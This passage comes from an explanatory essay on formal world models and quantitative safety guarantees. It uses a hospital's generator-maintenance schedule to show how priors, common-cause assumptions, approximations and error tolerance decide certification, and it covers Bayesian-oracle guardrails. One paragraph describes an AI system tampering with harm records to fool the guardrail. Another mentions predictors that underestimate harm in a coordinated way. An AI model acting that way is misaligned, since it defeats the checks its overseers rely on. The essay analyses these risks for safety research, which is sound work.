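Published estimates lie on both sides of that line. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses US nuclear plant records from 2006 to 2020. For emergency diesel generators in groups of three, it puts β at 0.73% for failures to start and 1.44% for failures to keep running. If each generator still fails 1 time in 100, the hospital passes with 0.73% and fails with 1.44%, so whether it gets the certificate can depend on which kind of failure the model counts.

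The beta-factor model also simplifies, by assuming that a shared cause always stops the whole group. Ma and Kvarfordt give separate estimates of how often it stops two generators and how often all three. With these estimates, only about 0.35% of failures to run stop all three, and the hospital passes again. The evidence is thin. The estimate for failures to start is based on one shared-cause event in fifteen years, and the 90% interval for the share that stops all three is 0.007% to 0.88%.

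Other equipment does much worse. In the same nuclear data, about 6% of the blockages that extreme conditions cause in groups of three water-intake screens affect all three. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. The number of shared-cause failures in a given equipment group ranged from none at some installations to a great many at others. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that published the study, has since updated the values in a newer handbook.

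None of these figures comes from a hospital. The nuclear data cover the right kind of machine, though probably under much stricter maintenance, and the oil and gas data cover a different kind. Even within one data set, someone has to decide which years are still relevant. US plants recorded about 33 shared-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about 3 a year in 2017–2020. When analysts moved the data period from 1991–2005 to 1997–2015, a generic estimate of the chance that a shared cause disables both members of a pair fell from 0.04 to 0.02.

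The engineer must also decide which machines belong in the same shared-cause group. The NRC advises analysts to leave a component out of a group if they judge it different enough to need separate failure data, and it warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Suppose the hospital's third generator comes from another maker. If the engineer treats it as independent of the other two, with β at 10% for that pair, the chance of a blackout is (0.001 + 0.009²) × 0.01, or 0.11 in 10,000, and the schedule passes. If both makers buy the same starter motor, the true chance may be closer to 10 in 10,000.

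| What the engineer assumes (each generator fails 1 time in 100) | Chance that all three fail, per 10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 0.01 | Pass |
| β = 10%, all three in one group | 10 | Fail |
| β = 10% for two generators, third unrelated | 0.11 | Pass |
| β = 0.73%, nuclear diesels failing to start | 0.74 | Pass |
| β = 1.44%, nuclear diesels failing to run | 1.45 | Fail |
| Failures to run, 0.35% of which stop all three | about 0.4 | Pass |
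| β = 15%, oil and gas detectors | 15 | Fail |

### Probabilities or a list

A modeller can estimate the probability that a starter motor fails, given enough starts, but human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They instead propose nondeterminism, in which the model lists each person's possible behaviours without probabilities and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every combination. A listed behaviour can itself involve chance, so a technician might be "careful, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip".

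How the engineer models a single mistake can decide whether a schedule passes. Suppose that one valve feeds all three generators, and that a technician who closes it for servicing may forget to reopen it. If the engineer leaves this mistake out of the model, the chance of a blackout stays at 1 in a million. If the engineer puts the chance that the valve is shut during a power cut at 1 in 50,000, the chance of a blackout rises to 21 in a million, and the schedule still passes. If the engineer includes the mistake without a probability, the upper bound on the chance of a blackout becomes 1, because the verifier must cover the case in which the valve is shut when the mains fail. No schedule that includes servicing can then pass.

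The rejection points to a real weakness in the building, so it is not a good reason to avoid lists. The hospital could fit a valve to each generator and require a test start after each service, before the technician touches the next machine. The slip would then stop only one generator. The probability that the other two both fail would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the specification's limit. Any shared cause of failure between those two would push the probability over that limit.

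The list is part of the model, so writing it still falls to whoever writes the model and to any experts who audit it. An expert on diesel engines may know little about what tired technicians do at the end of a shift. The technicians know, but they may have reasons not to say.

The guarantee must hold for every behaviour on the list, so adding a behaviour can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. An engineer who wants the certificate therefore has an incentive to keep the list short. Some behaviours have to be left out, because no schedule would work if a technician deliberately disconnected all three generators. An engineer who leaves out sabotage has judged it either unrealistic or the security department's responsibility, and the certificate should state which.

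Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their differences. A grid operator can predict the evening demand of a million households fairly well, but the hospital depends on one or two technicians, too few for their differences to average out.

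### Whose questions the model can answer

Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, argue that choosing what to represent in a model, and how, is a normative decision, though many modellers would call it technical. They distinguish these choices from endorsing a fact. Somebody who endorses a fact makes a claim that may be false, and Harvard and Winsberg reserve the term inductive risk for that danger. Choices about what to include in a model and how to depict it are judged by whether they are adequate for a purpose. Sometimes only a false value is adequate. For example, a climate model may vary the strength of gravity from the equator to the poles to make up for leaving out the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation.

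Representational risk is the risk of making a representational decision that is inadequate for one's own purpose or someone else's, and of causing harm by it. Purposes reflect what people value, so values directly affect the choice of what to represent. When someone endorses a fact, values might play only a lesser role, such as deciding how much evidence is enough.

Harvard and Winsberg's main example is the clinical trial. A company that tests a new drug against a placebo may publish a true result, but doctors usually want to know whether the drug beats the treatment they already prescribe, which the trial does not test. The harm comes from what is left out, even though nobody has endorsed a falsehood. When the companies that pay for most trials choose comparators, trial lengths and patients in ways that hide side effects, Harvard and Winsberg think the resulting gaps may amount to an injustice.

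The dialysis patients are in the same position as the doctors. This case also shows a gap in the four questions for spotting a contestable judgment. One is whether the certified result changes when one option replaces another. The chance that all three generators fail is the same whether the model has a single on–off variable or counts the running generators, so an auditor using that question would judge the on–off variable harmless. Auditors should therefore also ask which specifications nobody can write in the model, and who would have wanted them.

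Harvard and Winsberg argue that choices about what to study also affect which claims people go on to accept, so it is of little use to separate innocent early choices from serious later ones. They are answering the objection that choosing what a model represents only shows the familiar influence of values on what scientists study, which Winsberg, writing with Parker, had earlier conceded in part for climate models. Other people also inherit these choices. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who, with one colleague and a deadline, made up a model's assumptions in a week and still sees researchers in a distant country using them.

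The category of representational decisions is very broad. It includes whether to store time in hours or minutes, and it is hard to find an ethical question in that choice. But it is useful for an auditor to distinguish whether a model is a sound abstraction from whether it represents the right things. Soundness is a question of fact, and an engineer can be wrong about it. The right things to represent depend on who will rely on the model, so even a perfectly sound model can represent the wrong ones.

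### Accurate without being exact

Defenders of formal world models answer worries about omission with Ammann's point that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. In formal methods terms, a safety guarantee needs a sound model (everything it implies is true) but not a complete one (everything true follows from it). The modeller therefore does not need the full data on starting conditions that an exact prediction would require.

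Sceptics answer that settling for less than an exact prediction helps very little, because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world at all. For example, a world model used to protect a computer has to separate safe programs from programs that exploit a flaw nobody has discovered yet. If it cannot, a cautious verifier will block every program. But building a model that can do this probably requires nearly as much ability as the AI system being checked has.

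Defenders point out that engineers already prove narrow claims. A bridge designer can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and a cryptographer can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. The sceptics reply that people can check these cases with existing tools, so the proposal has to prove useful on harder ones, where safety may depend on almost anything.

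Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the scenarios people fear most involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This is plausible, but a model that an AI system can plan with may not be one that a person can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy where people are involved.

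The sceptics seem to have a point even in the easy case of the generators. Suppose the engineer makes no assumption about how far the failures depend on one another. In the worst case, all three generators always fail together, and the chance of a blackout is 0.01, or 100 in 10,000. That bound is sound but too high for the hospital to be certified. To certify it, the engineer has to claim that less than about 1% of failures share a cause, and the only way to support that claim is to trace the fuel lines in the basement.

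## Choosing starting probabilities

The engineer can trace the fuel lines to learn how many failures would share a cause, but not how often a single generator fails. The 1 in 100 used so far was an assumption, and the log of 100 clean starts does not establish it. A generator that fails 1 time in 500 would start cleanly 100 times in a row 82% of the time, and one that fails 1 time in 5,000 would do so 98% of the time. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the hospital is at twice its limit with a failure rate of 1 in 500 and well within it at 1 in 5,000.

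To calculate a probability from the log, the engineer has to decide how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. Even Jeffrey's scientist, who only reports probabilities, needs this starting point. Statisticians call these starting probabilities the prior. Combining the prior with the data gives a new set of probabilities, called the posterior.

### Bayes' rule and the generator log

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a generator is either good (it fails to start 1 time in 1,000) or poor (1 time in 50). A good one has a 90% chance of getting through 100 starts without a failure, and a poor one has a 13% chance. After 100 such starts, an engineer who began with even odds should put the chance that the generator is poor at 13%, while one who began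 90% sure that it was poor should still put it at 57%.

A real failure rate *p* can take any value from 0 to 1, so engineers usually spread the prior over that whole range with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives each *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). Updating it only requires counting outcomes, so after *n* clean starts, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the expected failure chance is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

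Three priors are easy to defend for the hospital. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. The engineer could also base a prior on the maker's record. If the maker reports 998 factory starts without a failure, adding them to the uniform prior gives Beta(1, 999). The table assumes that a tenth of failures share a cause.

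| Prior | Expected failure chance after 100 clean starts | Chance that all three fail, per 10,000 | Verdict | Clean starts needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0098 | 9.8 | Fail | 999 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.0050 | 5.0 | Fail | 500 |
| Maker's record, Beta(1, 999) | 0.0009 | 0.9 | Pass | 1 |

The hospital would need 999 clean starts to pass under all three priors, about ten times as many as it has. Testing each generator once a week, it would take almost six more years to collect them. If the specification instead required a 95% probability that each generator fails less than 1 time in 1,000, the hospital would need 2,994 clean starts to pass under all three. It would fail that requirement today under the maker's prior, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

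The prior can strongly influence the result whenever the true rate is around 1/*n* or lower, where *n* is the number of observations (*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, 2024). The hospital has 100 observations and needs to know about rates near 1 in 1,000, so its choice of prior matters a lot.

The certificate depends almost entirely on the maker's record, because the hospital's own 100 starts lowered the expected failure chance only from 0.00100 to 0.00091. But the maker probably tested new engines with fresh batteries in a heated hall. If the engineer counts each factory start as half a hospital start, the chance of a blackout rises to 1.7 in 10,000 and the schedule fails. The schedule passes only if each factory start counts as at least nine-tenths of a hospital start, and neither log contains evidence about the right weight.

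### Priors meant to be neutral

An engineer who distrusts the maker might want a prior that favours nobody. Statisticians have proposed several, often called reference or non-informative priors, and their advantage is that nobody can adjust them to suit a client. However, *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that each is flat on a different scale. The uniform prior is flat in the chance of failure itself, the Jeffreys prior in an arcsine transform of it, and the Haldane prior in the logarithm of the odds. Someone who knows nothing about a generator has no obvious reason to prefer one scale to another.

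These priors also have different justifications. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) contrasts José Bernardo's approach, which looks for the prior with the least impact on the posterior, with E. T. Jaynes's, which uses symmetry and, where symmetry is not enough, information theory. For yes-or-no outcomes, Jaynes's symmetry argument leads to the Haldane prior. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) notes that this prior yields a proper posterior only after at least one success and one failure, so it does not help the hospital. The engineer would have to wait for a generator to fail before getting an answer, and more reliable generators would make that wait longer.

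Jeffreys also proposed a different prior for cases where every trial succeeds. Under the uniform prior, no finite run of successes makes it probable that a thing will never fail, and scientists who believe in well-tested laws object to this. Jeffreys therefore assigned a lump of probability to "never fails" and another to "always fails". *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc. With a quarter of the prior in each lump, 100 successful starts make it 98% probable that the generator will never fail. The chance of a blackout falls to about 0.2 in 10,000, and the hospital passes. This prior is sensible for a law of physics but unreasonable for a diesel engine, and it takes someone who knows about diesel engines to recognise that.

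### Asking people who know

Expert elicitation means interviewing specialists and turning their answers into a prior. This prior includes knowledge that the neutral priors leave out, for example that nobody sells generators that fail half the time, but it depends on which specialists are interviewed.

In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference* (2022), Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues asked six psychologists at one university what "small-to-medium" effects look like in their fields. Each expert placed virtual chips on a grid, putting more on values that seemed more plausible. The most plausible difference between two groups ranged from 0.1 standard deviations for one expert to 0.6 for another, although four of the six were fairly close. The researchers then reanalysed 1,710 published tests with each expert's prior. The strength of the evidence changed,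 but the qualitative conclusion often did not. That is reassuring for psychology, where each test has data on the effect, but less so for the hospital, which has not yet observed a failure.

A closer parallel is the rupture of large pipes in nuclear reactors, which is so rare that records alone cannot establish its frequency. A panel of experts estimated it for the NRC's 2008 report *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. The experts broadly agreed about what makes pipes break, but their frequency estimates varied much more. The group estimate depended most on how the analysts combined the individual ones. Geometric means came close to the middle of the panel's estimates, while arithmetic means were significantly higher.

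The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose three engineers put a generator's failure chance at 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.005. Using the geometric mean, 0.0008, the blackout chance is 0.8 in 10,000 and the schedule passes. Using the arithmetic mean, 0.0019, the blackout chance is 1.9 in 10,000 and the schedule fails. The arithmetic mean gives more weight to the most pessimistic engineer, which may be what patients would want. The NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every use, and its staff considered all the alternative analyses when they drafted a rule on pipe breaks.

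### Taking the worst of many priors

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method that requires less from the expert. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that a complete prior forces people to state more than they know. When failures are rare or absent, those extra assumptions can drive the conclusion. An assessor may be able to defend only one claim, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure chance is below 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors fit that claim, and the method finds the one that makes the system look worst.

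For a claim that the failure chance is below some bound *p*, after *n* clean trials, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. A share θ, the assessor's confidence, sits exactly at the goal ε, and the rest sits just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence that the claim is true is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With θ at 90%, ε at 1 in 10,000 and *p* at 1 in 1,000, the hospital's 100 clean starts raise its confidence only from 90% to 90.8%. Reaching 95% takes 830 clean starts, or about 5,700 for an assessor who began only 10% confident.

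Zhao and colleagues worked through the same calculation for self-driving cars. A RAND study had found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started out 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, and one who started out 10% confident would need 476 million. The method can therefore require more or less testing than the standard one. But no amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim stricter than the goal the assessor started with.

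The worst prior also depends on the question. If the hospital asks for the expected failure chance, the worst prior that fits the 90% belief gives 0.00049, and the schedule passes. Reusing the two-point prior from the formula above would give 0.00018, which is much too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior in this way always makes the result too optimistic. With 10% confidence instead of 90%, the worst expected failure chance is 0.011, and the schedule fails badly.

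Engineers can use the method inside a formal world model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) used it to estimate the chances of catastrophic failure that a program then reasoned over. In robust Bayesian analysis, statisticians apply the same principle more broadly by computing a result under a whole set of priors and comparing the highest and lowest answers. This is the best reply to the objection that priors are arbitrary, because if every prior in the set leads to a pass, nobody has to defend any one of them.

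Someone still has to choose the set of priors. It cannot include every prior, because one of them assigns probability 1 to the generator failing half the time, and no log could change that. A set of just the three priors from the first table gives blackout chances from 0.9 to 9.8 in 10,000, and the hospital passes only if the engineer drops two of them.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the set of priors matters. Under a uniform prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and took the worst prior that agreed with them, the requirement rose to 46,861. Moving one boundary between the ranges lowered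 it to 39,294, with no new evidence about the software. Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute", and accept that for very high reliability the partial prior will strongly influence the result.

The method still improves the argument, because a hospital manager can ask an engineer why they are 90% confident of meeting the 1 in 10,000 goal, whereas few managers could question the shape of a Beta curve. Here the engineer would have trouble answering, because the uniform prior and the maker's 998 clean starts together support only about 10% confidence in meeting that goal.

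### Priors over whole theories

So far the prior has covered one number in a model whose structure the engineer had already fixed, but it can also cover the structure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bayesian induction, which spreads probability over many world models and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The usual prior favours simple theories. In its standard form, a theory's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it as a program. This prior is attractive because it covers theories nobody has thought of yet and no expert has to rank them.

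A prior that favours shorter theories can also favour the wrong one. The model in which generators fail independently is shorter than the model with a shared fuel tank. If the tank takes 20 more bits to describe, the simpler model starts about a million times more probable. The log cannot correct this, because both models predict the same results when generators are tested one at a time. The length of a theory also depends on the programming language, and in a language with a built-in command for shared tanks the gap could almost vanish. A large body of varied data outweighs such differences, but 100 test starts do not.

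*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this kind of very broad, simplicity-based prior more cautiously. Its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal would be risky. The paper proves that the agent, when acting on its own, will not trigger any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has triggered it. It lists a version that a computer could run as future work.

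### A Bayesian oracle as a guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, make the most direct attempt to turn a prior over theories into a safety guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the member who correctly foresees harm could be outvoted. Listening to the most alarmed member would be safe, but a large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster. The paper's solution is to listen to the most alarmed member among those whose theories are still plausible enough.

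One method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A guardrail then blocks any action that is too dangerous under at least one of the remaining theories. A theorem shows that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the remaining theories at any step. This holds even when the data do not come from independent trials.

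The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Since α is smaller than this bound, the true theory then always stays on the list, so the maximum over the list is at least as high as the true value.

The guardrail's decision can depend on the prior. Suppose the engineer gives 90% to the theory that generators fail independently and 10% to the theory that a tenth of failures share a cause, with each generator failing 1 time in 100 under both. Testing generators one at a time leaves these probabilities unchanged, because both theories predict the same results. With α at 0.05, the shared-cause theory stays on the list, and the guardrail blocks the schedule because the chance of a blackout under that theory is 10 in 10,000. If the engineer had given the theory only 1%, it would drop off the list, and the guardrail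 would approve the schedule based on a blackout chance of 0.01 in 10,000. If the shared-cause theory is true, the theorem's protection at δ = 5% requires α below 0.005 with the 10% prior and below 0.0005 with the 1% prior. The engineer can't check this condition without knowing which theory is true, so in practice must decide how improbable a theory can be before the hospital stops guarding against it, which is another judgment about risk.

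The bound gives no protection if the true theory has a prior of zero, so Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assumes a sufficiently broad prior. But a prior spread evenly over a million theories gives each one a millionth, and α then has to fall below 1 in 20 million. Many theories stay on the list at that threshold, and some of them will predict harm from harmless actions.

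Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and an unusually high payoff caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with a uniform prior over all 1,024 possible payoff rules, so the true one was always included. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the possible rules. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, large values of α usually led to an underestimate. The experiment is a fair test of α, but it provides little evidence about priors that leave out the true rule.

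In another case, the model's harm variable means that harm has occurred under one theory, and that somebody has recorded harm under the other. As long as the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative probability stays where the prior put it. An AI system that learned to interfere with the records would make the second theory look better. The proposed defence is to keep α small enough for both theories to stay on the list, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt at interference.

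### Later work on the oracle

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an AI system might do under every world model compatible with its observed behaviour, so it needs no prior over those models. The authors acknowledge that covering every possibility may be a limitation, and they still have to define the class of models.

Prediction does not guarantee a better guardrail in practice either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model's forecasts to restrain AI agents. Relying more on the forecasts did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the forecasts could reduce the number of tasks completed and cost much more to run. The paper did not test the Bayesian oracle, so its result bears on the general strategy but does not contradict the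 theorem.

Bengio's group has since moved to a larger design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI system to approximate the posterior over statements about the world, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The prior covers causal models written as programs and favours short ones. It must give every model in the class nonzero probability, and the class must contain a correct model. Bengio and colleagues defend the second requirement by arguing that a computer program can express any known scientific theory.

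Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that training does not favour them. But the theorem measures safety against the posterior instead of the real world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make an honest predictor wrong, and that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also exclude cases where someone deliberately designs the prior or selects the data so that honest answers lead to harm. In the hospital's case, a maker could do this simply by reporting only its successful factory starts.

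## Choosing approximations and how much error to accept

Once the hospital's engineer has chosen a prior, the verifier still needs a single figure for the chance of a blackout, and the exact calculation is often too slow or difficult. Modellers then replace a quantity or process with one that is easier to compute. Each replacement introduces some error, and the engineer has to decide how much to accept.

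That decision sets the error tolerance, the largest gap between model and reality that the modeller accepts. It is easily confused with the risk limit, the highest probability of harm the specification accepts. The hospital's risk limit of 1 in 10,000 is in the specification, but the error tolerance may not be written down anywhere. The risk limit covers the danger that all three generators fail even though the model is right about them, while the error tolerance covers the danger that the model is wrong.

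### Four common shortcuts

A point estimate replaces a range of possible values with one of them. Suppose the generators fail independently at a common but unknown rate. With the uniform prior and the 100 clean starts, the average failure chance is 1/102, and cubing it gives a blackout chance of 0.94 in a million. But the true rate may be well above or below the average, and cubing gives the high rates far more weight. Averaging the cube over the whole posterior gives 6/(102 × 103 × 104), or 5.5 in a million, almost six times as much.

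Both figures are far below the limit, so the shortcut does no harm here. With only 30 clean starts, though, it would give 0.31 in 10,000 where the full average gives 1.67, enough to turn a fail into a pass. The gap also grows with redundancy. With four generators and 100 starts, the full average is about 23 times the shortcut's result. (The earlier figures, in which a tenth of failures share a cause, barely change, because the shared part is never cubed.) Cubing the average would be exactly right if the three machines had unrelated failure rates, so an engineer who chooses between the formulas is also making an assumption about whether those rates are related.

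Time steps cause a different error. Suppose a model with hourly steps records only at the start of each hour whether the hospital has power. A 20-minute blackout that is equally likely to begin at any moment spans the start of an hour a third of the time, so a true risk of 2 in 10,000 appears as 0.67 in 10,000 and passes.

Coarse time steps also distort anything that grows. Suppose a cooling fault leaves an engine 10 degrees too hot, and the excess grows continuously at a rate of 50% an hour. After four hours the excess is 74 degrees. A model that updates it once an hour, using the value at the start of the hour, gives 51 degrees, and one that updates it every quarter of an hour gives 66. If the engine cuts out at 60 degrees above normal, the hourly model wrongly shows it still running. Numerical analysts have proved a bound on the error of this method. Here the bound is 118 degrees for hourly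 steps, which is too loose to be useful, and 1.2 degrees for 36-second steps. So the engineer can make the model more accurate by using more computing time. But calculating the bound also requires a limit on how sharply the temperature curve can bend, which comes from the engineer's description of the fault.

An engineer can also simplify the dynamics themselves. A diesel engine's fuel consumption depends on its load, its wear and the weather, but the model might use a flat 40 litres an hour. A 1,000-litre tank then lasts 25 hours. If tests show that real consumption stays within 10% of that figure, a sound model uses 44 litres an hour, so the tank lasts 22.7 hours and fails a 24-hour requirement. The 10% bound holds only for the tested loads. Dalrymple and colleagues address the same problem with the laws of physics, which are accurate only in certain domains, by having the specification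 also forbid moving the system outside those domains. The hospital could likewise forbid running a generator above its tested load.

With sampling, the engineer simulates many power cuts and counts the blackouts. If 10,000 simulated cuts produce none, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a blackout is below 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 simulated cuts without a blackout. This is a bound, but someone has to choose the 95% confidence level.

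Some sampling methods are guaranteed to reach the right answer only if they run for ever. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at level 6 or 7 on their scale for verifiers, below the levels they count as strong, because nobody can tell how far off the answer is when the computer stops. Yet the ways they suggest to learn a world model from data depend on such methods. Exact Bayesian induction usually takes too much computing, so they propose approximating it with a neural network, or with a technique that keeps many candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. Both should get closer to the true posterior with more computing. They add that sampling can estimate the network's remaining error. Unlike a bound, however, such an estimate can be too low.

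### How small errors add up

By Dalrymple and colleagues' rule, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the error tolerated per step. The table uses hourly steps.

| Period | Steps | What the guarantee is worth if ε is 1 in 10,000 | ε needed to keep model error under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 99.8% | 1 in 240,000 |
| One week | 168 | 98.3% | 1 in 1.7 million |
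| 30 days | 720 | 93.1% | 1 in 7.2 million |
| One year | 8,760 | 42% | 1 in 88 million |

Suppose the verifier shows that a schedule keeps the chance of a blackout over the next day below 1 in 10,000, and the engineer has accepted an ε of 1 in 10,000 an hour. Because ε applies to each hour, model error can contribute up to 24 in 10,000 over the day. The hospital therefore knows only that the chance of a blackout that day is at most about 25 in 10,000.

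To keep the real risk within the limit, the engineer has to leave room for model error. Half the limit could allow for blackouts that the model predicts and half for the model being wrong, which requires an ε of about 1 in 480,000 for a one-day certificate. Regulators call this kind of allowance a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to include one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers often fail to allow for errors in the assessment or for safeguards that work less well than expected.

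The formula is easy to misuse because ε applies to each step. If an engineer switches from hourly steps to one-minute steps and keeps the same ε, the one-day guarantee drops from 99.8% to 87%. The choice of time step is routine only if the engineer also converts ε.

The 42% in the last row is a lower limit on the hospital's chance of avoiding a blackout for a year, not an estimate of it. The calculation treats every model error as if it caused a blackout, and most errors do not. It also assumes that the chance of an error in each hour is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the diesel is contaminated, and it stays contaminated all year, the model is wrong in every hour or in none, and the guarantee for the year is 99.99%. But if ε is only the chance of error in each hour taken separately, the worst case is that no two errors occur in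 the same year, and the guarantee could be as low as 12%. So the engineer has to judge how errors cluster as well as how common they are, as with generators that share a fuel tank.

Evidence for a small ε is hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that the model errs less than once in 10,000 hours, the hospital would have to observe it for about three and a half years without an error. Showing the figure in the last row this way would take about 30,000 years. Anyone who writes that figure into a safety case is relying on physics, the design of the equipment or an unsupported assumption, and is accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense.

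### Shorter horizons

The usual remedy is to certify a shorter period. The hospital can certify tomorrow's work instead of the year's, read the battery voltages and fuel levels again the next morning, and then certify the day after, so each certificate covers only 24 steps.

Shortening the period doesn't reduce the error by itself, since 365 daily guarantees multiplied together give the same 42%. The benefit comes from the new measurements, which stop yesterday's wrong prediction from feeding into today's and give the engineer a chance to notice that the model is drifting. Errors that the measurements can't reveal, such as a shared fuel line missing from the model, will still recur every day.

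The risk limit has to shrink along with the period. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a day allows a 3.6% chance of a blackout over a year. If patients need the risk over a whole year to stay within 1 in 10,000, the daily limit has to be 1 in 3.65 million. Keeping the model error within that limit again takes an ε of 1 in 88 million. The shorter horizon therefore helps only a hospital that needs one safe day at a time.

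A short horizon also misses harm that builds up slowly. Postponing an oil change will not stop an engine tomorrow, so a verifier that looks only one day ahead will approve the postponement every day until the engine seizes. Control engineers handle this by requiring each period to end in a state from which a safe next period is possible. Somebody then has to define that state, and the definition must include much of what the longer model would have contained.

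On some mornings no schedule will pass. The hospital then needs a backup, like the safe fallback that a runtime monitor switches to. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller safety specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. Ammann's plan for ARIA's programme goes further, proposing to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. The hospital's backup might be a rule that nobody touches a generator that day, which is safe for one day but would leave the generators unserviced if it stayed in force for two months.

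### Deriving a risk limit from benefit and harm

So far we have assumed a limit of 1 in 10,000. The simplest way to derive a limit is to compare what the hospital gains from a schedule with what it could lose. If the benefit is *B* and the harm is *H*, the schedule is worth running as long as the probability of harm is below *B*/*H*. Suppose the AI system's schedule saves £10,000 and a total blackout would do £100 million of harm. The limit is then 1 in 10,000. If the harm were £1 billion, the limit would be 1 in 100,000.

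At that limit the hospital only breaks even on average, so it should aim to stay well below it. Model error also counts towards the limit. If it contributes 24 in 10,000 over a day, the expected harm could be as high as £240,000, to save £10,000.

The harm is usually the less certain of the two figures, and the limit is inversely proportional to it. An engineer who thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm would be £100 million and a 10% chance that it would be £1 billion should use the average, £190 million. The limit is then 1 in 19,000, or 0.53 in 10,000. The schedule that passed based on the maker's test record, with a blackout chance of 0.9 in 10,000, now fails. If nobody can put an upper bound on the harm, the acceptable probability goes to zero and no schedule can pass, which is a serious difficulty for using this method on the most dangerous AI systems.

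The calculation also needs a baseline for the schedule. Ammann gives the example of a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which for the hospital means no servicing. If unserviced generators would black out the hospital in 50 of 10,000 power cuts, a schedule with a risk of 20 in 10,000 would pass a relative limit while exceeding the absolute limit by a factor of 20. The same schedule might be much riskier than the present maintenance contract, which is another possible baseline.

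A bigger weakness is that the formula adds up gains and losses in pounds regardless of whose they are. The hospital saves the £10,000, but the patients suffer the blackout. A patient on a ventilator might reasonably ask why they should accept any extra risk to save the hospital money.

### How regulators set theirs

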